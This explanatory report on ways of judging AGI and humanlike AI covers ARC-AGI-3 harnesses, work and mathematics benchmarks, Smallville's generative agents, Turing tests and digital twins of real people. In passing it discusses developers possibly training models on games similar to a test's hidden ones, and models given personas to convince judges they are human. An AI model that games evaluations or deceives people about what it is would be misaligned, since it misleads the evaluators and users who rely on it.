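Either number can be defended. The people in the baseline remembered their earlier thoughts, so the adapter is closer to their conditions. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. It now publishes both results. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, since a model that remembers its earlier thoughts still has to work out the rules of a game.

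A harness from Duke University, built for particular games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness relied on its builders' understanding of the games they had seen, and that understanding did not transfer.

With the adapter and the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In these games at least, it learned as quickly as people do. In the standard harness, it kept notes in an improvised, algebra-like notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. Other models soon did well too, and ARC Prize's results page lists best scores of 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

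Chollet had already said that he would regard any rapid improvement on the test as real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring. He had expected the test to last about a year, according to a post quoted on a mirror of the forum Hacker News, but it lasted about six months.

The models cost more per game than the human testers. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in the set that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect run cost about $4,100, or $75 per game.

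### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said at launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and said so again when GPT-6 Astra came close to one. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules, behave the same way every time and always contain a goal to find. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the test covers one part of human intelligence, adapting to new problems. He was very confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Aguilera Briones says that tests of this kind may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

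The foundation's 2026 competition results make that possibility harder to dismiss. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. This is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, although the contest used a different private set of games. Entrants build their systems for the contest, and nobody considers the winner an AGI. A high score is evidence of general ability only if the developers did not prepare the system specially for the test.

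Outsiders cannot fully check that for a commercial model. Even if the games are kept private, a developer could train a model on thousands of similar invented games, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists as a form of overfitting. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra. If it did, the result would still show competence at a broad family of games, but it would be much weaker evidence about how the model learns something new.

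### Older proposals

GPT-6 Astra's release prompted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to announce that AGI had arrived, much as Brockman had suggested, but neither named a test. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, which is linked to the main academic conference on AGI, therefore collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the years and looked for Astra's results on them.

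Several of the older proposals test practical competence. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* says people often attribute this test to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree as other students do. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires it to do the jobs that people ordinarily get paid for. All three are demanding because each involves many small problems that nobody has written down in advance, such as finding the lecture room or the coffee filters.

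The Society had direct results from Astra for ARC-AGI-3 and for tests of mathematics, computer use and office work. It had to rely on earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. The evidence in the Society's summary comes from software and written problems, and none of it comes from working in a kitchen, taking a degree course or doing a job.

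The Society also included ten tasks from a bet that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to discuss the characters and plot. Five others are to write obituaries without inventing anything, master a new video game within minutes or hours, write a sound legal brief, produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

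In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if the model managed even five of the tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair complaint about the three prizes, since hardly anyone has won even one, but it doesn't apply to the film or the obituaries. A system that did only the seven easier tasks would fall one short of eight but still be more versatile than most people.

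Existing results provide some evidence about whether systems can do some of these tasks, but not conclusive evidence. For instance, success at ARC-AGI-3 makes it more likely that Astra could master a new video game, but commercial games are longer and messier, and many run in real time.

The Society warns against crediting one system with what several systems did. Within days of the claims by Huang and Brockman, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. Astra's part in this shows only that it could formalise the proof, not that it could discover it. A company that owns a chess program, a translation program and a calculator does not have a general intelligence.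 It could reasonably claim the combined abilities of several models if it linked them in one product that automatically passed work to the right model, but somebody would have to test that product.

### Professional work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by work, so benchmarks made of office tasks come closer to its definition than puzzles do. According to Business Standard, these benchmarks matter because a model has to keep working toward a goal through many decisions, corrections and uses of software, instead of answering a single question. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken roughly 75 minutes. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that, between the same two models, scores rose from 53.6% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional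 tasks in real software, and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with many steps.

These percentages show steady progress in competence, but they don't measure it relative to human ability. A score of 59.3% could be better or worse than a professional's, depending on how many of the tasks a professional would finish in the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mostly compares the company's models with each other and with Anthropic's. It puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. That helps customers choose a model, but it doesn't show whether the model outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

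An employer would also want to know how consistently the model gets the same job right. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five of its attempts at AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so somebody would have to check its work. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

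Most of these figures come from the company selling the model, and they can change. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found five altered figures. The stated rate at which the model made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

Independent measurements support the general picture. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2, which had set the index's record of 174 earlier that month. The index ranks models only against each other, so it does not show where a human worker would rank.

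Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who used GPT-6.2 Astra for their own work, and they were less impressed than its scores might lead one to expect. At Every, a company of about 30 people that tries new models on its own coding, writing and design, nobody who tested it switched back to it. They found it worse at writing than before, and said it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Others praised it for hard mathematics and for finding faults in code. Mowshowitz thinks it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, but they suggest why benchmark scores might overstate a model's usefulness. A benchmark task is already a clear assignment with a checkable result, while in many jobs much of the work is defining the assignment.

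### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have solved mathematical problems that no person had managed to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard for many optimisation problems. In November, Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

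These results can't have come from answers in the training data, because there were no answers. They show superhuman competence at finding proofs. When OpenAI was still testing Astra internally, Marcus warned against concluding much more than that. A brilliant mathematician may be a poor writer or a bad judge of people, and Marcus sees no reason to expect a machine's talents to be more even. He also thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof and generate endless practice problems with answers that are certain to be right, but can't do either for a military strategy.

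Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, added that OpenAI had not said which problems its system tried and failed to solve. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reproduced about half of the early results within a day, using a model that was already public. Marcus wondered whether the real advance was in finding problems that a certain kind of search happens to solve. The later proofs make this less likely to be the full explanation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The missing list of failures matters for judging reliability, but less for judging whether a machine can do such work at all, since people accept a human mathematician's proof without asking for such a list.

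Marcus's other point, that solving open problems is different from building theory, has held up better. He cites a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao for the distinction. Building theory includes deciding which ideas are worth having, whereas the famous conjectures were all questions people had already asked.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The cut-off date would keep the answer out of the training data and limit the system's experience, much as Chollet's definition demands. A success would be hard to dismiss, but a failure would not show that the system was below the human level, because almost everybody alive in 1911 would also have failed.

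### Research on AI itself

Developers also use AI systems to help build better ones. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

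This is evidence of competence in a skilled and valuable job, and it comes from real work instead of an exam. But METR measured what people and AI systems at a company achieved together. Progress could double because AI systems do the whole job of a researcher, or because they write code and run experiments so quickly that human researchers can try many more ideas. Only in the first case would the systems be human-level researchers. OpenAI has separately judged that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

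## Simulated characters that seem human

A system can seem human without being able to prove theorems or win unfamiliar games, and vice versa. Designers of games and interactive stories pursued believability for its own sake, wanting characters with the illusion of life that Disney's animators had achieved. They mostly wrote rules by hand, as in *The Sims*, but nobody can write a rule for everything that might happen in an open world. In Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, the researcher Joon Sung Park recalls that the field abandoned the goal in about 2013 because it seemed too difficult.

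Language models made simulated characters that seem human look possible again, because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) used a language model to run Smallville, a virtual town that became the pattern for later simulations of this kind.

### A town of 25 residents

Smallville has a café, a bar, a college, shops and homes. Each of its 25 residents is a generative agent, a simulated character that runs on a language model with added memory and planning. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, very weak by the standards of 2026. Each resident was first described in a single paragraph. John Lin's describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind.

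At every step, the model writes a sentence about what the character is doing, and the software turns it into movement on a map and shows a few emojis above the character's head. Users can talk to the characters or change their surroundings. If someone types that Isabella's stove is burning, she turns it off and remakes her breakfast. Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that verbs like these are shorthand and that the characters, like Disney's, have no genuine agency.

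The model also determines how objects respond, so a coffee machine jams only if the model generates that outcome. When Isabella makes an espresso, the software prompts the model for the machine's new state, and the model outputs that the machine is now brewing.

### Memory, reflection and planning

The main technical problem was memory. Two days of experience would not fit into GPT-3.5's prompt, and squeezing it all into a summary made the characters vague. When someone asked Isabella what she was passionate about, she talked about cleanliness and organisation in the café. The software therefore keeps a memory stream for each character, a dated list in plain English of everything the character has noticed or done. Whenever the character has to act or speak, the software looks up the most useful entries, which it ranks by

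$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. To calculate relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the two lists are. Before adding the three quantities, it rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

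Suppose Maria, a student, runs into Isabella at the café, and her memory stream has only three entries. The arrows show the rescaling.

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria cleaned her room | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Isabella asked Maria to help decorate for a party | 10 | 0.951 → 0.75 | 5 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.25 |
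| Maria asked Klaus out | 40 | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 1.20 |

If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the request for help and the date with Klaus, and Maria will probably talk about decorations. The rescaling matters more here than the rate of decay. The oldest memory has lost only 18% of its recency, but rescaling gives it a score of zero because it is the oldest of the three. Changing the decay factor to 0.99 would only lower the middle memory's recency score from 0.75 to 0.73.

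With only raw memories, the characters could not draw conclusions. When someone asked Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. When the importance scores of a character's recent events totalled more than 150, the software gave the model the latest 100 entries and prompted it for three broad questions that those entries could answer. The software then retrieved memories relevant to each question and prompted the model for five insights, along with the entries that supported them. The insights went into the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them. Characters reflected two or three times a day. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

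The characters also needed plans, because actions that were believable individually could make an unbelievable day. When the software prompted the model for what Klaus should be doing at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m., he ate lunch three times. In the full design, the model first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides it into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. When a character notices something, the software uses the model to determine whether the character should react, and a reaction leads to a new plan for the rest of the day.

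### What the human baseline proves

To test whether these additions made the characters more believable, Park and colleagues interviewed them at the end of a two-day run. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflection. Some depended on events in the town, such as who was running for mayor, but others did not, such as what to do about a burning breakfast.

Each question got five answers. One came from the full architecture, three came from versions that lacked some or all of the memory stream, and one came from a crowdworker (someone paid to do small online jobs) writing in the character's voice. One hundred raters each watched a replay of one resident's life, with access to that resident's memory stream, and ranked sets of answers by believability. TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players, turned the rankings into scores.

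| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers in character | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Park and colleagues describe the gap between the top and bottom conditions as an effect of about eight standard deviations. The standard deviation here is the uncertainty in each condition's rating, about 0.7 points. It shrinks as more people take part, so four times as many raters would have roughly doubled the effect without any change in the answers. If the standard deviation instead measured how much individual answers vary, an effect this large would mean that practically every answer from the full architecture would beat every answer from the version without memory.

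TrueSkill has a separate setting for how much a competitor's performance varies between matches, with a default of 4.17 points. If the study kept that default, the gap between the full architecture and the version without memory was about two standard deviations. The full architecture would then outrank that version about 93% of the time and the crowdworkers about 88% of the time.

The software's advantage is over a weak baseline, though. Park and colleagues say they did not intend the crowdworkers to represent the best that people could do. The crowdworkers had to learn about a stranger's week from a replay and a long list of events, and software that searches the list will naturally do better than someone who skims it. A fairer human baseline would have been a good actor with time to prepare, or a real person answering questions about a week they had lived through.

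The crowdworkers also did not do significantly better than the version without memory, which left a resident called Abigail unaware of her acquaintance Rajiv. Either the workers made little effort, or the raters gave a lot of credit for fluent writing. Either way, beating the workers is poor evidence of human-level believability. It is no evidence of fidelity, because Smallville's residents were not based on real people. Researchers later tested simulations of 1,052 real people.

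The comparison between versions is more informative, because they used the same language model and answered the same questions. Adding the record of observations raised the rating by 4.43 points, adding planning raised it by another 1.24, and adding reflection by another 3.01. Some of this gain was inevitable, since a character with no memory cannot know who is running for mayor. The study probably understates the value of planning, because raters judged written interview answers, which don't show mistakes such as a character eating lunch three times.

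### The Valentine's Day party

Park and colleagues also let the town run for two game days to see what the residents would do together. At the start, only Isabella knew she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and only Sam knew he was running for mayor. Maria had a crush on Klaus.

Isabella invited people she met and spent the afternoon before the party decorating with Maria's help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. By the end, twelve residents had heard about the party, and five of them had come. Eight residents, including Sam himself, knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked what residents said they knew against the memory streams and found the conversation in which each had learned the news. The number of pairs who knew of each other grew from about 50 to about 222, out of 300 possible pairs. Only 6 of 453 answers about other residents were made up.

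The party was emergent behaviour, meaning a pattern that nobody wrote into the instructions, although the instructions did include the idea of a party. Language models are trained on text that describes a great many parties, in which people usually invite friends and put up decorations. It was less predictable that the news would reach people through a chain of separate conversations and that five of them would turn up at the right time. This was a single run, without a comparison run in which the residents had no memory or plans, so it does not show how often the party would succeed or which components it needed.

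Of the seven who heard about the party and stayed away, three gave a reason. Rajiv, a painter, for example, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. An observer might find this lapse very human, but it could equally be a fault in the planning software, and nobody could tell which by judging believability alone.

Other failures were easier to recognise:

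- Some residents started having lunch at the bar after they learned it existed.
- Some walked into an occupied bathroom because college bathrooms usually have room for several people, or entered shops that had closed.
- Tom knew that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure whether there was a party.
- Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*.

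The residents were also too polite. Mei ended chats with her husband by telling him it had been good talking to him, as always. Isabella hardly ever turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and she later said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect this came from training language models to follow instructions. It would be a serious problem in a longer simulation, because characters who agree with everybody lose their personalities over time. Simulating 25 residents for two days had already cost thousands of dollars, and much larger societies were simulated only later.

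### The Turing test

The Turing test avoids one weakness of the Smallville study because the human speaks for himself or herself. The judge can also ask anything. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing meant the test as a thought experiment about what digital computers could become, and practical contests became common only in the 1990s.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a test close to the one people usually attribute to Turing. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose the human. The 284 participants were undergraduates in San Diego and online workers, who took turns as the judge and the human. Some models got only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they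 were human. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a third experiment, with 205 new online workers, each game lasted 15 minutes.

For comparison, the study included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and fills in stock replies. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

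| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | Not tested |
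| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A machine passes if judges do no better than chance at picking the human. All three models with a persona passed. The judges identified ELIZA as the machine most of the time, so they were not just guessing.

A perfect imitation of a person would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73% overall. The judges were noticing a real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each conversation with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They also point out that some people seem more human than others, and that the human players might have done as well if they, like GPT-4.5, had pretended to be a 19-year-old who uses slang.

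The judges rarely tested intelligence. Small talk came up in 61% of the five-minute games, and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a player was human. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour, because a machine that instantly does a difficult sum reveals that it is a machine. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) interviews Bergen, who thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

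He also said that models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so, since they needed the researchers' persona to pass. A later experiment by Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, casts some doubt on this. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions from the game description given to human players, adding only that its answers should match the human's in length. The game was in Finnish and had no time limit. They expected the model to fail because training data contains relatively little Finnish, but it passed, with 17 of the 36 judges right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

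With so few games, though, the study could easily have missed judges who were right two times out of three. Segersven and Henttonen found that judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, mainly because they thought only a person would write colloquial Finnish. The researchers see the test as measuring whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

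### Differences that people miss

If judges cannot tell a machine's answers from a person's, either the answers are the same or the judges are overlooking something. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these possibilities using experiments with more than 3,800 human judges. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories that involved irony, deception or misunderstanding, and judges saw one human answer and one GPT answer. A simple statistical program using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones 98% of the time and GPT-5's 92% of the time. Human judges did better than chance against both models but much worse than the program, and they found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4.

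Free conversation also contains signs that a speaker is a machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The human judges had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%. The persona also cut Claude's accuracy, from 96% to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero's. Some of the automatic judges' advantage may come from training on text by the older models they were judging.

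These models were therefore believable but still distinguishable from people. Believability depends on what people notice, so a model can pass even if a detector identifies its text. However, the pass is not evidence of fidelity, because the text still differs measurably from what people write.

People are also better at spotting machines in some settings than in others. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse aloud, human evaluators identified the type of dialogue correctly 73% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, who all also acted as judges. The models sometimes passed for people, but the human participants were still partly recognisable as human. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to spot.

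### The ELIZA effect

Critics' more general objection to believability is that people see minds where there are none. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect, after a very simple program to which people attributed human qualities. *AI and its consequences for the written word* describes a modern form of it, in which readers take clear writing as a sign of clear thinking and feel that somebody is on the other side of a chatbot. This inference is not valid, although its conclusion could still be true.

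People can easily make the same mistake with Smallville. Someone who watches two small figures stand together under a pair of emojis imagines most of the friendship between them. Park and colleagues warn that users may become emotionally attached to such characters even when they know the characters are software, and recommend that the characters disclose this.

ELIZA's score in the Turing test gives this objection some support, since nearly a quarter of judges in the five-minute games chose it over a real person. But Jones and Bergen found that judges often chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI system. These judges were wrong about how machines behave, which is a different error from believing that a program has a mind because of a few stock replies.

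The best reply to the objection is that an illusion is hard to sustain. A program without memory can greet someone, but it cannot ask on Tuesday about a photography project that the person mentioned on Monday, as Sam did with a resident called Latoya. To keep a character consistent for two days, a system must store information, retrieve it and use it to choose what to do next. The Turing test supports this argument less than one might expect. Among online workers, ELIZA's share of wins was about ten percentage points lower in the 15-minute games than in the 5-minute ones, but Llama's share was lower by about the same amount. Fifteen minutes is also too short to require the kind of memory that Smallville's characters had.

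The checks against the memory streams are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how human the characters seem to observers. When twelve residents can each report a party, and their memory streams show that they heard about it, the software has carried the information from one conversation to another, which is a small piece of competence.

However, the characters' human-like behaviour came from the whole system. GPT-3.5 alone had Klaus eat lunch three times, and the researchers built the memory stream and the planning procedure around it. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call these additions a workaround. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra got similar help from its harness.

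A functioning memory also doesn't show that anyone is having the experiences. One morning in Smallville, Eddy told his father John about the piece of music he was writing, and when Mei asked after their son, John passed on the news. Viewers can confirm in the memory stream that the software stored the first conversation and used it in the second. But their only evidence that John is proud of his son is the dialogue, which a language model could have written without feeling any pride.

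## Simulated individuals compared with the real people

Smallville's residents had no real counterparts, so nobody could test how accurate they were. Park's next project began with real people because he wanted simulations that could help people design policies. He explained in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025) that these would have to be accurate as well as believable.

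### One agent for each of 1,052 people

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, race, region, education and politics. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, using a script by sociologists that covered topics from their life story to their views on race and policing. To simulate a participant, the software gave a language model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and an instruction to imitate that person.

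The participants and their agents then did the same tasks. They answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They played five economic games, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. They also took part in five experiments, including one on how people assign blame when they think somebody meant to cause harm. The human participants repeated everything two weeks later.

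The repeat was necessary because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it would be unfair to blame an agent for failing to match someone who doesn't match themselves. Park and colleagues therefore report

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{how often the agent matches the person}}{\text{how often the person matches their own earlier answers}}$$

Normalised accuracy is the rate at which agents match people's answers divided by the rate at which people match their own. On the GSS, these rates were 68.85% and 81.25%, giving a normalised accuracy of 85%. The agents got about three in ten answers wrong, so, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, 85% is not the share they got right.

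A normalised score is also hard to interpret unless we know what a poor simulation would score. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, and agents given only a few demographic facts (age, gender, race and political ideology) scored 71%. The interview therefore raised the score by about 14 points.

The normalised score can exceed 100%. Suppose someone has no firm view on a yes-or-no question and answers at random, saying yes 80% of the time. If asked twice, they will give the same answer only 68% of the time. A program that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised score will be 80/68, or 118%. An agent could therefore score 100% and still behave differently from the person.

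The other results were weaker. The normalised correlation was 80% for personality and 66% for the economic games, where agents based on interviews didn't make significantly smaller errors than agents based on demographic facts alone. In the experiments, the agents and the participants reproduced the same four of five findings, and their effect sizes had a correlation of 0.98. But one experiment had an effect more than ten times as large as any of the others, and getting that one roughly right almost guarantees a high correlation.

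### The same people with a newer model

In November 2026 the team revised the paper under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, dropped 27 GSS questions that were too similar to interview questions, and added agents that also had the person's answers to other survey questions.

| What the model had to go on | GSS answers matched | Normalised | Big Five correlation | Average error in games (0–1 scale) |
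|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own repeat | 79.5% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Opus 5.5 is a much more capable model than GPT-4o, but with the interview alone it matched hardly any more answers. The comparison is rough because the questions differ slightly, but it suggests that the content of the interviews limited accuracy more than the model's ability did. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one GSS question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

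The personality results show why a high correlation can mislead. When the agents had only demographic facts, the correlation was 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as you would get by giving everyone the average score for each trait. The interview and survey answers together reduced the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 for people repeating the questionnaire.

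In the games, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and none of the agents did meaningfully better than that. Their choices were too close to those of a player who only wants to maximise earnings. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals what people say they value, which may differ from how they behave when money is at stake. The agents also exaggerated the effects in the experiments, by a median factor of 4.9 even when they had the richest information.

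Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, which sells such simulations, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but their financial interest is a good reason to look at what other groups have found.

### Independent tests of digital twins

Many researchers call a model of a particular person a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether somebody would share a news article or apply for a job. Each twin's prompt included the real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and finances. The same people then took part in the new studies, so the researchers could compare each person with their twin.

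The accuracy score depends on how far the simulated twin's answer is from the real person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
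| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts improved the correlation, but it raised accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model with only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. With the full information, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each prediction is still one point off. Even the improved correlation of 0.20 is low, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

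*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models can infer people's personalities from their writing, also concluded that a model can have a low error without having learned anything about the individuals. It only has to predict something near the average for everyone, because most people are fairly close to average on most traits.

These results differ from Park's partly because Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, while Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person. A high correlation is easier to get across questions. A model that predicts only that people generally like libraries more than parking fines will have a high correlation across those questions for almost anyone, even though it can't predict who likes libraries most.

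How well a simulation matches a person also depends on the content of the questions. In the 2026 version of their study, Park and colleagues confirmed that agents with only demographic facts were closer to a generic simulation than to the person. Agents with both the interview and the survey answers were closer to the person, matching them 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. But those agents were predicting some GSS answers from other GSS answers, while Peng's twins were asked about new topics. A person's views on abortion are more useful for predicting their views on the church than their choice of luxury handbag.

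### Lost variety and uneven errors

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate each of several thousand members of Pew's survey panel. The prompts included demographic details, 71 answers from an earlier survey, and observations about the person that another model had written in the role of a social scientist. Across nearly 300 questions, the share of simulated members giving an answer differed from the share of real members giving it by an average of 12 percentage points.

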